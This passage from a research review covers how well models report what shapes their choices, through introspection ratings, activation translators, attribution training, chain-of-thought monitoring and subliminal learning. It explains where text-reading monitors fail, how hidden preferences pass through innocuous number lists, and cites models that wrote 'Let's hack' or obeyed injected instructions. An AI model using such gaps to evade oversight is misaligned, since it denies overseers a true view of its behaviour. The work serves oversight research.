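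Atkinson and colleagues hypothesise that a preference stored late in the network can determine a choice but is stored too late for the earlier layers that turn information into a description to use it. If they are right, a model could have a name for an influence and still be unable to report it. The same might be true of some image cues, although this experiment used only text.

They also tested whether accurate reports come from the same parts of the model as the choices. They trained 32 pairs of models, each pair on a new character. One model in each pair was built on the early version and the other on the later version. For each model, they estimated how much every part of its new add-on contributed to choosing and to reporting, then compared the two patterns. The average similarity was 0.34 for models that reported accurately and 0.08 for those that did not, on a scale where 1 means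 identical and 0 means unrelated.

This method could be useful for influences without names, because nobody has to understand a report to check whether it shares a cause with the behaviour. At present it can only tell groups of models apart, because many individual models' scores overlap. All the accurate models were built on the later version and all the inaccurate ones on the early version, so the measure may reflect some other difference between the versions. A few accurate models had low similarity scores. Atkinson and colleagues suggest these may be "correct confabulators", which give the right answer through a process unconnected with their choices.

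### Ratings that change what they measure

Another way to get numbers from a model is to ask it to rate its current state. In *Quantitative Introspection in Language Models*, Martorell (2026) had small models hold conversations about everyday topics and asked them at each turn to rate how happy they were from 0 to 9. To measure the corresponding internal state, Martorell found the direction in activation space that separates happy from sad replies and calculated how far the activations lay along it. The study did the same for interest, focus and impulsivity. Martorell took no position on whether the models feel anything.

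The printed ratings were nearly useless because the models kept giving the same few numbers. Martorell therefore averaged the digits, weighting each by the probability the model gave it. If a model gives 6 a probability of 10%, 7 a probability of 70% and 8 a probability of 20%, its average rating is 7.1. If the probabilities change to 5%, 60% and 35%, the average rises to 7.3, although the most likely answer is still 7.

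In the first version of the paper, these averages followed the internal states fairly well. A rising curve fitted to the averages and internal states explained between 12% and 54% of the variation in the main model, depending on the concept, and as much as 93% in a larger model. Pushing the activations towards "happy" also raised the ratings, so the link was causal. Martorell concluded that numerical self-reports were a workable way to track a model's internal states.

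A revised version from later in 2026 was much more cautious. It compared the internal state before and after the rating question and found that the question changed the state. The rating mostly reflected the state after the question, and there was no strong evidence that it tracked the state before. Describing a face can similarly interfere with a person's memory of it. Models up to 27 billion parameters showed no clear improvement.

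The ratings also weren't specific to the state the question asked about. A happiness rating, for example, could be less closely related to the internal measure of happiness than to the one for interest. In six of the seven models in the size comparison, ratings were on average less closely related to the internal measure of the state being rated than to that of one of the other three states. A model's ratings of itself also resembled its ratings of the user.

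Changing the activations still changed the ratings in the expected direction, so the revised paper did not overturn the causal result. It shows that this result isn't enough, because asking for a rating may change the internal state, and the rating may also respond to other things. The revised paper advises against using a rating as a measure of an internal state unless researchers have shown that it tracks the state as it was before the question.

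A model can use numbers to report degrees it has no words for, but the researcher asking still has to name what the scale measures, and nobody can do that for a direction picked at random.

### Defining a direction by example

Researchers can use labelled examples to ask a model about a direction in its activations without naming the direction. In 2025, Li Ji-An and colleagues ran a language model on short sentences about everyday actions, such as telling a baby that one loves or hates her. They gave each sentence one of two labels, depending on how far the model's activations lay along a chosen direction. The model then read a list of labelled sentences and predicted the labels of new ones. It did better than chance, which the researchers took as evidence that models can monitor their own activations.

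Singh and colleagues found a simpler explanation. Some directions separated right actions from wrong ones, so the model could predict the labels by judging whether the actions were right. Other directions came from the main ways the activations varied. For these, a simple classifier that was given only the words' input vectors, before the model had processed them, did at least as well as the model. The task therefore did not require privileged access.

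The researchers then removed the meaning by shuffling the right and wrong labels at random. They trained a classifier on the model's activations to predict the shuffled labels, which gave them an arbitrary direction. The activations still determined the label of every sentence, so a model that could read them perfectly would have made no mistakes. But accuracy fell almost to what a model would get by always choosing the more common label. They found this in two sizes of Llama and in a Qwen model.

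Of these experiments, this one comes closest to asking models to report an internal feature that has no name, and they could not do it. However, they may have failed because they had too few examples, not because they lacked access to their activations. When a state consists of several thousand numbers, even an outsider who could see all of them might need thousands of labelled sentences to learn an arbitrary direction. The researchers also did not test whether the direction affected anything the model did, so it may not have been an influence.

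## Can new words, translators or training widen what models report?

Models that failed to learn an arbitrary direction in their own activations had only a list of labelled sentences to learn from. Other experiments have given models more help, by training a new word into them or training them to say what changed their answers. Researchers have also trained separate models to translate activations into text, and have used examples instead of words to teach people what a system has learned. Nearly all the successes so far involve features that people could already describe.

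### Teaching a model a new word

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, taught new words to Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google. A language model has a vector for every token in its vocabulary, and the researchers added one for a made-up word, say "blick". They added "Give me a blick answer" to each of 700 questions and paired the questions with answers that had some property, such as being one sentence long. They then trained only that vector to make answers of this kind more likely.

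They did this separately for seven properties. To measure a word's effect, they calculated how far it moved Gemma from its usual behaviour towards the training examples:

effect = (score with the word − usual score) / (score of the training examples − usual score)

Gemma's usual answers averaged 42.9 sentences, and the single-sentence examples averaged 1.2. A word that cut the average to 15.8 would close 27.1 of the 41.7-sentence gap, an effect of 65%. The new words had an average effect of 92%.

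Training never included a definition, but Gemma could often give one when asked. It defined the word for wrong answers as "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers". To get fuller definitions, the researchers asked Gemma twelve open questions about each word and had a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, condense the replies into one instruction. They then replaced the word in a prompt with this definition. An accurate definition should change Gemma's answers about as much as the word does.

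| Property of the answers | Effect of the new word | Effect of the definition | Effect of the best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Average of all seven | 92% | 83% | 39% |

This is a good way to test a self-report because it compares the definition with behaviour rather than with what sounds reasonable. It also revealed a failure, in which "like" made up about 9% of the words in Gemma's answers with the new word but only about 3% with the definition.

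Even that partial success may not reflect self-knowledge. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that Gemma used "like" often in its replies to the twelve questions and that Gemini detected this. The same could have happened with other properties. If Gemma answered every question about "blick" in one sentence, a reader could define the word from the length of the replies alone.

### Definitions that work only on machines

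When the researchers asked Gemma for synonyms of the single-sentence word, one of its suggestions was "lack". The word seemed unrelated, but asking Gemma to "give me a lack answer" cut the average length of its answers from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's median answer from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words "machine-only synonyms".

A report made of such words could pass the plug-in test even if a human reader learned nothing from it. Biederman and Shiffrar tested their instructions for sexing chicks on people, and a definition meant for human overseers would also need to be tested on people.

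Some of the synonyms seem to reflect where training started. The researchers used the vector for "single" as the starting point for the word that made Gemma overuse "like". Gemma gave "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single" as synonyms for this word, but none of them had an effect above 5%. Training apparently changed the word's effect without much changing the synonyms Gemma gave for it.

Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, had shown how far apart a vector's effect and its apparent meaning can be. They worked with GPT-2, a much older model, and trained a short sequence of vectors to serve as an instruction, for example to classify film reviews as positive or negative. A common way to interpret such vectors is to replace each with the nearest word in the vocabulary. The researchers added a penalty to the training loss that kept the vectors close to a text of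 their choice:

total loss = error on the task + *γ* × distance from the chosen text

Here *γ* sets how much the distance matters. They tried 62 texts, including random sentences and instructions for other tasks, on five classification tasks. On average, the nearest words matched the chosen text almost exactly, while accuracy fell by about 2% or less on four tasks and 2.3% on the fifth. On film reviews, it fell from 92.4% to 91.9%. An instruction that sorts reviews well could thus read as computer code. The effect was stronger in larger versions of GPT-2.

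The researchers forced this mismatch, so the result doesn't show how often it occurs by itself. But because it can occur, looking up a learned vector's neighbours is not a safe way to interpret it. Asking the model and then testing its answer, as Hewitt and colleagues did, is safer.

Most of the properties in their study are easy to describe. The hardest was being "likely", which meant that Gemini would give the answer a higher average probability than it gave a reference answer. This definition is exact, but few readers could say what such an answer looks like. When asked for a likely answer with the new word, Gemma produced one 67% of the time, compared with 28% when the prompt contained five examples instead. However, a word for "short" that the researchers trained at the same time produced likely answers 72% of the time, so the "likely" word may partly have meant "short". The "likely"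 word still helped when they also asked for an answer full of numbers, even though few of those answers were short. The experiment tested whether the word could control Gemma's answers, not whether Gemma could define it.

The researchers also let Gemma read the new words but not write them. To report an unnamed texture this way, a model would have to write the new word, and its readers would need a sample of the texture to know what the word meant.

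### Translating activations into text

Researchers can train one model to describe another's activations instead of asking the other model about itself. In 2024 Alexander Pan and colleagues proposed the LatentQA task, in which a model receives activations and an ordinary question about them. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained more general models to do this. An activation oracle starts as a copy of the model it will study. Its prompt contains a question, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?", and placeholder tokens, where the researchers add the studied model's activations to the oracle's own. They trained the oracles on about a million examples to answer questions about hidden instructions, classify texts and predict the words before or after a given set of activations.

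They then tested the oracles on models that other researchers had trained to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. An oracle named the word in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of reading activations. Its training had included no activations from models trained to keep a secret.

To train an oracle on questions, researchers need to know the answers, so they need words for what it should find. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, removed much of this requirement. They trained two models together. One turns an activation vector into a short text, and the other receives only the text and tries to rebuild the vector. If the rebuilt vector is close to the original, training reinforces the text. The researchers measured success as

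variance explained = 1 − (average squared error of the rebuilt vectors / variance of the original vectors)

Always guessing the average vector scores 0, and perfect rebuilding scores 1. The models scored between 0.3 and 0.4 after learning to imitate Claude's summaries of the input text. Further training raised the scores of three Claude models to between 0.6 and 0.8.

This comes close to measuring how much of an internal state ordinary English can convey. Between 20% and 40% of the variation was lost, but some of that could still be put into words, because the score was still rising slowly as training continued. The researchers also checked whether the texts contained a hidden code. Paraphrasing the texts, shuffling their points or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in their ordinary meaning.

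In one of the researchers' examples, a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a line of code that rewarded even ones. Claude usually gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the translations of its activations did. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the translations, converted the original and edited versions back into vectors, and shifted Claude's activations by the difference between the two. Claude gave odd numbers more often, which is good evidence that the translations had captured something that affected its choice. However, the reward was also written in the prompt, so a reader could have guessed that it mattered.

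### A good reconstruction can come from a false description

A translator can score well even when its descriptions are wrong. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that the variance explained measures how closely vectors match and doesn't check the claims in a description. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) adds that training compares each description with only one target vector, so a description never has to rule out other accounts of what the vector contains.

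*How robust are natural language autoencoders* tested how much this matters in a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. The researchers first trained a translator on deliberately bad guesses, such as that a baking recipe was about dogs. After the usual further training, it rebuilt the activations nearly as well as a translator that started from sensible guesses, yet 99.3% of its statements were implausible. The system had in effect developed a private language out of English sentences. Even when the translator started from sensible guesses, its statements became less plausible as training went on.

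The Claude translators appear to do better. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that most of the translators' claims were at least related to the input text, but a substantial share were false. For example, one translator, given a passage about Korean historical records, named a source that the passage never mentioned. Claims were more reliable when they concerned general themes rather than specific details, and when they recurred at several points in the text. All these checks used claims about the input, which researchers can compare with the text, but they have no such check for claims about what the model was thinking.

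### Whose knowledge does a translation contain?

A translation can also be accurate without revealing anything about the model. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) examined tests from earlier studies, such as naming a country's currency from a model's activations. A Llama model trained on LatentQA averaged 64% on six such tasks, and so did the ordinary version given only the original text. With a Ministral model, the trained version averaged 61% and the ordinary version, given only the text, averaged 68%.

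Activations often contain enough information to reconstruct the text that produced them. Li and colleagues reconstructed this text and had an ordinary model answer from it, and that model did as well as the translator on most of the tasks. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) acknowledges that oracles are hard to evaluate because they could be answering from reconstructed text. Li and colleagues also tested translators with knowledge that was missing from the model whose activations they translated, and found that the translators often answered from their own knowledge.

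Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, give the best reply to this objection. They asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age group from a post, the period of a book from an excerpt, or someone's native language from an essay they had written in English. They then asked the same questions but replaced the text with translations of a few of Qwen's own activations. Qwen was more accurate with the translations for almost all of the 32 wordings they tried. The activations seem to have contained information that Qwen did not report when asked directly.

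This result is encouraging for influences that are hard to describe, because nobody could easily list all the habits of style that reveal a writer's first language. But the translations only had to convey the language, which has a name, and not those habits. Claude Opus 4.8 was also much more accurate than Qwen from the text alone, so a stronger outside reader might make the translations unnecessary.

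### Contents without causes

Knowing what is in a model's activations is different from knowing what influenced its behaviour. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested whether translations help identify those influences. Their system searches ordinary conversations for odd behaviour, then edits the prompt to find the cause. In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function called randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 answers. When the system renamed the two parameters "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in 1 of 30.

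The researchers then gave another model, Claude Opus 4.8, the original conversation and a proposed edit, and asked whether the edit would change the behaviour. Some edits had changed how often the behaviour occurred by at least 50 percentage points, and others by at most 15. Opus did no better when it could also consult an activation oracle or a natural language autoencoder. Other predictors and settings gave the same result. The translations almost always mentioned both the feature and the behaviour, but they explicitly stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that had an effect.

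Bazzani and Mossing found something similar with black squares like the ones models tend not to mention in their reasoning. They showed Qwen 30 questions with a square marking the right answer, then one with a square marking a wrong answer. When Qwen got the last question wrong, they removed the misleading square to see whether it had caused the error. A judge then tried to determine this from a translation of Qwen's activations. Changes to the translator's design improved most of their other results but not the judge's accuracy, which also stopped improving early in training. They suggest that the activations may contain little information about what the model would have done without the square.

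That would be a serious limit, since an influence is by definition a difference between what a model did and what it would have done otherwise. But Karvonen, Ong and colleagues point out that the information may instead be present but missed by current tools, or stored in the model's weights rather than its activations.

All these tests of translators used features with names, such as secret words, ages and parameters, because a judge needs a right answer to check against. A natural language autoencoder could let researchers test features without names. They could inject a random direction into a model's activations, as in Lindsey's experiments, then check whether the second model can rebuild that direction from the translator's text. If it can, people could try to match the text to other activations containing the same direction. If only the second model succeeded, the text would be like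 "lack".

### Training models to credit what changed their answers

Models often fail to mention influences that have names, so one possible approach is to train them to do so. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) first measured how well existing models do. They gave models questions to which a user had added a suggested answer, and told them to end by stating what their answer relied on. To test whether the suggestion mattered, they ran each question four more times without it. They counted the suggestion as influential if the model had followed it but gave the same answer in at most one of those four runs. They counted it as not influential if the model had not followed it, or gave the same answer in three or four of the runs. They excluded the remaining cases, in which the model gave that answer twice.

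Nine of eleven frontier models credited only 1% to 31% of the suggestions that influenced them. The other two credited suggestions more often, but not very selectively. GPT-5 mini credited 71% of the influential suggestions and 65% of those that had made no difference, and GPT-5.5 credited 55% and 23%, respectively.

The researchers scored each model by averaging how often it credits a suggestion that mattered and how often it leaves out one that did not. A model that always credits the suggestion, or never does, scores 0.50. GPT-5.5's rates were 0.55 and 0.77, for a score of 0.66, and none of the eleven models scored higher.

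They then trained several smaller open models with a method they call CREDIT:

1. The model answers a question and states what it relied on.
2. The researchers rerun the question without the added information, to find out whether it changed the answer.
3. They keep the model's reasoning and answer, but correct the final statement. It now either names the source or says "none".
4. They train the model on the corrected responses.

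The labels come from the model's own behaviour, so nobody has to judge its explanations. The table shows the scores before and after training. The last column includes only answers that agreed with the suggestion.

| Model | Before | After | After, agreeing answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.77 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.74 |

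The last column matters because a model could score well overall simply by crediting the suggestion whenever its answer matches it. That rule scores between 0.76 and 0.89 on all answers but only 0.50 on those that agree. The trained models did much better, so they had learned more than this rule. Training on shuffled labels had no benefit, which rules out practice with the format as the only thing the models needed.

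Training Qwen3-8B to mention suggestions in its reasoning did not carry over to its answers. After training, it reached 0.74 in its reasoning but stayed at 0.50 in the final statement a user would read.

### How far the training carries over

CREDIT's training covered suggestions from users, retrieved passages, outputs from software tools and answers from another AI. The training also helped Qwen3-8B with some sources it had not covered. The model's score rose from 0.51 to 0.75 for information attached to the question as metadata, and from 0.68 to 0.79 for suggestions from someone claiming expertise. Its score for notes in the system prompt barely changed, from 0.62 to 0.63. The gains on new sources were smaller when the researchers reworded those sources.

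When Qwen3-8B was trained more narrowly, on user suggestions alone, its score for tool outputs fell from 0.72 to 0.53. In 63 of 75 cases where a tool's output had changed its answer, it reported relying on nothing. A model trained only on text sources might similarly learn to report "none" when an image cue has changed its answer. Zhou and colleagues used only text, so their results do not show whether this would happen.

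Karvonen, Ong and colleagues trained models on a much wider range of causes. They used prompt edits from their investigations to teach the models to answer questions such as "If the parameters were renamed, would your description change?" Training made the models better at predicting the effects of edits in new conversations. They also got better at judging whether a hint had changed their answer, although training had not targeted hints.

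But the models may have learned general facts about their behaviour rather than how to observe it. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on both their own and each other's behaviour, and each model predicted the other about as well as the other predicted itself. The trained models also did not clearly beat Claude Opus 4.8, which had seen only the conversations. Similarly, Nisbett and Wilson found that outside observers could predict what participants would say.

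Predicting the effect of a known edit is also easier than naming a cause. When the researchers trained models to write open explanations, the larger model got somewhat better at crediting hints, but Qwen3-8B did not. The explanations helped weak models predict the effects of edits, but misled stronger ones with specific claims that were often wrong.

Belinda Li is more optimistic in *Introspective Interpretability*. Li argues that a model should need fewer examples to learn to explain itself than an outsider would, because it can reuse its own computations, and cites early experiments in which models explained their own computations better than other models could. Li also suggests the reverse, training a model's behaviour to match its explanations. That might push a model to rely on features it can describe, so that it learns not to be influenced by an unnamed texture rather than learning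 to report it. However, training a model to explain itself may change its behaviour, so that the labels used in training are no longer true.

Neither training study tested influences without a description in words. CREDIT's labels have to name a source. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues filtered out of their main evaluation cases where small changes in wording altered the output for no apparent reason, such as a character's name switching from Sarah to Anna. They did not expect anything a reader could currently put into words to predict these cases. Including the cases did not change their main conclusions, but they did not study them separately.

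A version of this training for images could at least teach a model to report where an influence was. If replacing a patterned wall changed the model's choice between two kettles, the training label could be "the wall behind the left-hand kettle", whether or not the pattern had a name. The model would then be pointing readers to the right place, much as Heimer Carlson did when he circled the critical area in pictures of chicks.

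### Teaching chess ideas through positions

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) made almost no use of language. They studied AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself and became far stronger than any person. They aimed to find ideas in its activations that human players did not have, and then to teach those ideas to grandmasters.

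AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring possible continuations of the game. For each position, the researchers compared the continuation it preferred with several it had rejected, and looked for a direction that separated them. In mathematical terms, they found the vector *v* with the smallest sum of absolute values such that

*v* · *z*⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻

at every step, where *z*⁺ is the activation vector for a position in the preferred continuation and *z*⁻ is the one for a position in a rejected continuation. The product *v* · *z* measures how far a position lies along the direction. Keeping the sum small sets most entries of *v* to zero, which removes irrelevant detail. The researchers reversed the inequality for plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece. Nobody had to say what the direction meant.

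Many of the directions they found were useless or already familiar, so they applied two filters. The first tested whether another program could learn the idea a direction represented. They took an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero that usually chose a different move from the final version in positions illustrating the idea, then trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. It improved more than when they trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games, so the examples taught it something specific. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates. The second kept only directions that they could reconstruct better from activations in AlphaZero's games than in human games, which removed 27.1% of those remaining.

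The researchers then showed positions illustrating the remaining ideas to four of the world's top grandmasters. All four got better at finding AlphaZero's moves after studying its choices. In one position, most players would continue an attack on one side of the board by capturing with a rook. AlphaZero instead moved its queen back to regroup its pieces on the other side, which was the only way to keep its advantage.

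The study had only four players and compared their later results with their earlier ones, so some of the improvement may have come from practice or from getting used to AlphaZero's style in general. The results from the weaker program are better evidence that the examples carried a specific idea, because the researchers compared those examples with random positions. People also needed exceptional skill to learn this way. Schut and colleagues chose grandmasters partly because they are so good at generalising from patterns on the board.

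This experiment comes closer than the others to conveying a feature with no known description. The researchers found the ideas without labels and selected them for being unlike those in human games, but the ideas may still be describable. "Move the queen back to regroup on the other side" is a fair description of the plan in the example, although it leaves out when such a plan is right. As with the chicks, people may find it easier to describe the ideas once they have seen the right examples.

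The researchers extracted AlphaZero's ideas and chose the positions, so AlphaZero did not report anything itself. With a vision-language model, researchers could find a direction that affects its choices, collect photographs that lie far along it, and test whether people who study the photographs can predict the model's next choice. They could then ask the model to pick photographs showing what had influenced it. If people learned as much from the model's selection as from the researchers', the model would have reported the influence without a word for it.

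## What does oversight that reads text miss?

Using chess positions or photographs to teach people what influences a model takes a lot of expert time. Reading what the model writes takes much less, and software can do most of it. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue for having an automated monitor, usually another language model, read a model's chain of thought. If the monitor flags something suspicious, the developer can block the response, replace it with a safer action or look into it further.

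### Why long tasks leave a written trace

A language model computes each token by passing vectors through a fixed stack of layers, from first to last. A result from a late layer can't go back to an early one unless the model writes it into a token and then reads that token. A model with 60 layers can therefore do at most 60 layers' worth of steps in a row before it has to write something. Any longer chain of steps has to go through the text, which serves as the model's working memory.

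This doesn't guarantee that people can understand the text. Korbak and colleagues think people usually can, because models first learn from human writing and tend to keep using words in their ordinary sense. Developers also train reasoning models mainly on whether the final answer is right, which puts less pressure on the reasoning to look good than on the answer. Models that misbehaved have written things like "Let's hack" and "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to". In the second, the model attributes its action to an outside influence, but that influence was itself a written instruction.

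On easier tasks, a model may write out its reasoning without needing to. A monitor that reads this reasoning can still catch some misbehaviour, but harmless-looking text is weak evidence that nothing is wrong. Models can also do a growing range of tasks without written reasoning. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was substantially harder to monitor than its earlier models and could do many more tasks without a chain of thought.

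### Influences that need no written step

A plan to sabotage a project would take many steps, but an orange background can make a click more likely within a single pass through the model's layers. Even when a task requires long reasoning, the text only has to contain the intermediate results the model will need later, not what produced them. Suppose an agent compares 20 hotels across several pages and writes down a shortlist. If warm light in a photograph helped one hotel onto the list, the text may give only that hotel's name and price, and every later step in the reasoning could be sound.

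Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that the text can leave out reasoning that matters and that some harmful actions may need little reasoning. Their argument mainly concerns misbehaviour that requires planning and avoiding detection, so it does not apply strongly to an influence like the light in a photograph.

Vision-language models depend on written steps to different degrees, and this also varies by task. Sánchez Villegas, Lewis-Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models*, checked which answer models favoured before they wrote anything and again after each step. The table shows results for two 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL on 436 maths problems with diagrams, where guessing would get about 25% right.

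| Model and version of the problem | Right before reasoning | Right after reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, problem also in text | 62% | 78% |
| Ordinary, everything in the image | 35% | 58% |
| Trained to reason, problem also in text | 29% | 70% |
| Trained to reason, everything in the image | 25% | 58% |

The version trained to reason could solve almost none of these problems without writing out its reasoning, which helps a monitor that reads the text. But on a set of easier science questions with pictures, most models were accurate after little or no reasoning, and more reasoning hardly helped. Choosing between two hotel photographs is probably more like the science questions. Models generally settled on an answer early and used the later steps to support it, so an image cue that affects a model's first impression could shape everything the monitor reads.

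### A monitor that knows what to look for

Sánchez Villegas and colleagues also tested whether a monitor could tell from the reasoning that a hint had changed the answer. They took the maths problems that were presented entirely in an image and added a misleading hint as text. The hint attributed a wrong answer to a Stanford professor, the user, a line of debugging output or a bribed member of staff. They ran each problem ten times with the hint and ten times without it, and kept only problems that the model usually got right without the hint. They measured the hint's total effect as the rise in the share of runs that gave the hinted answer. Every hint except the debugging line consistently had an effect.

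The monitor, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, did two tasks. In one, it was given the hint and had to determine whether the hint had influenced the model's answer. In the other, it was not told about the hint and had to determine only whether the model had based its answer on the image. Since the hint was the only other source of an answer, a good monitor could have detected its influence in both tasks.

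The researchers took their score from work on text-only models that Melody Guan and colleagues published in 2025. It combines sensitivity, the share of influenced answers that the monitor flags, with specificity, the share of other answers that it correctly leaves alone. In its simplest form,

score = sensitivity × specificity

A perfect monitor scores 1, and one that flips a coin scores 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. A monitor that flags everything scores 0, because its specificity is 0. The full score also adjusts for hinted answers the model would have given without the hint. If a model gives the hinted answer in 10% of runs without the hint and 50% with it, about 10 of every 50 hinted answers would have occurred anyway, so failing to flag those shouldn't lower the monitor's score.

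For models trained to reason, the monitor generally scored higher when it knew the hint. These models often mentioned the hint, so a monitor looking for it could find it. But their long, fluent reasoning also contained many details from the diagram, which made the answer seem to come from the image.

For older models without this training, the monitor did better when asked about the image. One of these models calculated an angle of 55 degrees, noted that this wasn't among the options, and chose the hinted 90 degrees without explanation. When the monitor was looking for the hint, it found no mention of one and concluded that the model had ignored the hint. When asked about the image, the monitor noticed that the answer didn't follow from the reasoning.

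In another example, a reasoning model correctly calculated a length as 2√3, checked it, and then wrote that it would follow the professor's different answer. The monitor still classed the final answer as based on the image, even though its instructions told it to class an answer as not based on the image when the model abandons what it saw.

*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) distinguishes three ways monitoring can fail: the text lacks the necessary information, the text contains it in a form that is hard to understand, or the monitor misjudges a clear text. The professor example is a misjudgment, so a better monitor might fix it. However, a second monitor did worse than the original on the image question. GPT-5.4-mini, which the researchers tried on two models and one hint, did about as well as the original. If a model never mentions a texture or colour that influenced it, the necessary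 information may be missing from the text, in which case a better monitor wouldn't help. *Monitorability Is Trainable* reports that training can make a model's reasoning more useful to monitors, but it is not yet clear how well the gains survive further training.

Sánchez Villegas and colleagues also drew the hints into the image. Most were about as influential and as easy to detect there as in the text. The debugging line had too little effect in the text to test, but it changed answers in the image. The same was true of a similarly subtle hint, while a more explicit one changed answers in both places, so subtle hints may be more influential in an image. The monitor's question about the image is less informative in this test, because a model that follows a hint drawn into the image is also relying on the image.

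The same ambiguity would arise with a booking website, where the light in a photograph and the quality of the furniture both reach the model through the image. A monitor could correctly answer "the image" without identifying which of them mattered. All the hints in this study were also written in words. If an influence had no name, nobody could describe it to the monitor, so they could only ask the kind of general question that was harder to answer for models trained to reason.

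### Preferences hidden in lists of numbers

A text can also influence a model that learns from it in ways that no reader would notice. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported subliminal learning, in which a teacher model passes a preference to a student through lists of numbers. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) repeated the experiment with teachers told to love a particular animal, actor or politician. Each teacher wrote 30,000 replies, and the researchers trained a student, initially a copy of the same model, on 10,000 of them. As a control, they trained a second student on lists from a model without the instruction.

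In one of the largest effects, a Qwen student model mentioned Donald Trump in about 78% of its replies, compared with about 0.06% for the control. Yet a simple classifier trained to tell a teacher's lists from ordinary ones had an AUC of only 0.53, where guessing gives 0.5.

The effect was smaller in Google's Gemma and almost absent in Mistral's Ministral. Some Qwen students became less likely than the control to name their teacher's preferred animal. Chess moves also transmitted preferences, though less strongly than numbers did.

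*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation. The instruction to love an animal shifts the teacher's activations in much the same direction whatever the prompt, and this affects which numbers it writes. As the student learns to predict those numbers, its activations shift in a similar direction, which also makes it more likely to name the animal. When the researchers removed this direction from the teacher's activations while it wrote the numbers, almost none of the preference reached the student. Undoing the shift in a trained student removed more than half of the effect.

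The researchers also shifted teachers in random directions, and students learned those directions too, although they acquired no recognisable trait. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to an influence with no natural description in words. The influence passed from teacher to student through text, but a monitor that read all of the text would have had nothing to report.

### How general is subliminal learning?

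Nief and colleagues argue that the effect is an artefact of low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains only a small add-on. For a table of 4,000 by 4,000 weights, for example, LoRA at rank 8 trains two narrow tables with 64,000 numbers in total, instead of all 16 million weights. They saw no transfer when they retrained all of a student's weights, and with LoRA the effect was strongest at intermediate ranks. A preference for wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4% at rank 32, but only to 10.3% at rank 512. At rank 32, the rate was only 12.9% when they removed the standard instructions that the student had seen in training.

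Later experiments contradict the broader claim. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) transferred preferences while retraining all the weights of Pythia-160M, a small model. Full retraining can also work for the Qwen model that Nief and colleagues used, if the student gets much more data. The failures that Nief and colleagues found seem to reflect particular training settings, and the effect is clearly sensitive to those settings.

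Tang and colleagues also found transfer between models with different starting weights, training data, sizes and architectures, but it was usually weak. When a Pythia teacher and student came from the same model, 97% of students favoured the teacher's animal more than any control student did, and the median gain was 35 percentage points. When the two models differed in both starting weights and the order of their training data, 19% of students did, and the median gain was only 0.8 points. But the largest gain in that group was 61 points, so a low median doesn't rule out a strong effect between two particular models.

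They also found a partial description of the signal. They built new lists by drawing each number at random, matching only how often the teacher began its replies with each number. These lists preserved 40% to 92% of the effect in the final Pythia models, and 5% to 36% in a second family of models, OLMo. So in some models, much of the influence comes from which numbers appear more often. Cloud's team had found that shuffling the numbers between replies removed most of the effect in a larger model, so the order of the numbers may matter more there.

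A table of these frequencies would completely describe that part of the signal, but a person reading it would learn nothing about the teacher's favourite animal. The student can name its favourite animal when asked, but these experiments didn't test whether it could say where the preference came from.

Most of this work concerns harmless preferences in small models. But it shows that filtering mentions of a trait out of a model's output is not enough to stop another model trained on that output from learning the trait.

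### What the alternatives cost and what they cover

Overseers can supplement the reading of text with methods that don't depend on what a model says about itself. The table compares them.

| Method | Main cost | Does the influence need a name? | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the chain of thought | One reading of each text | Usually | Anything the text leaves out |
| Changing inputs and rerunning the model | Many runs for each change | No | Changes that nobody tries |
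| Automated search for unmentioned biases | Up to thousands of runs for each suspected factor | Yes | Factors that the searching model doesn't propose |
| Comparing activations or weights | Access to the model's internals, and sometimes extra training | No | What a detected pattern means or does |

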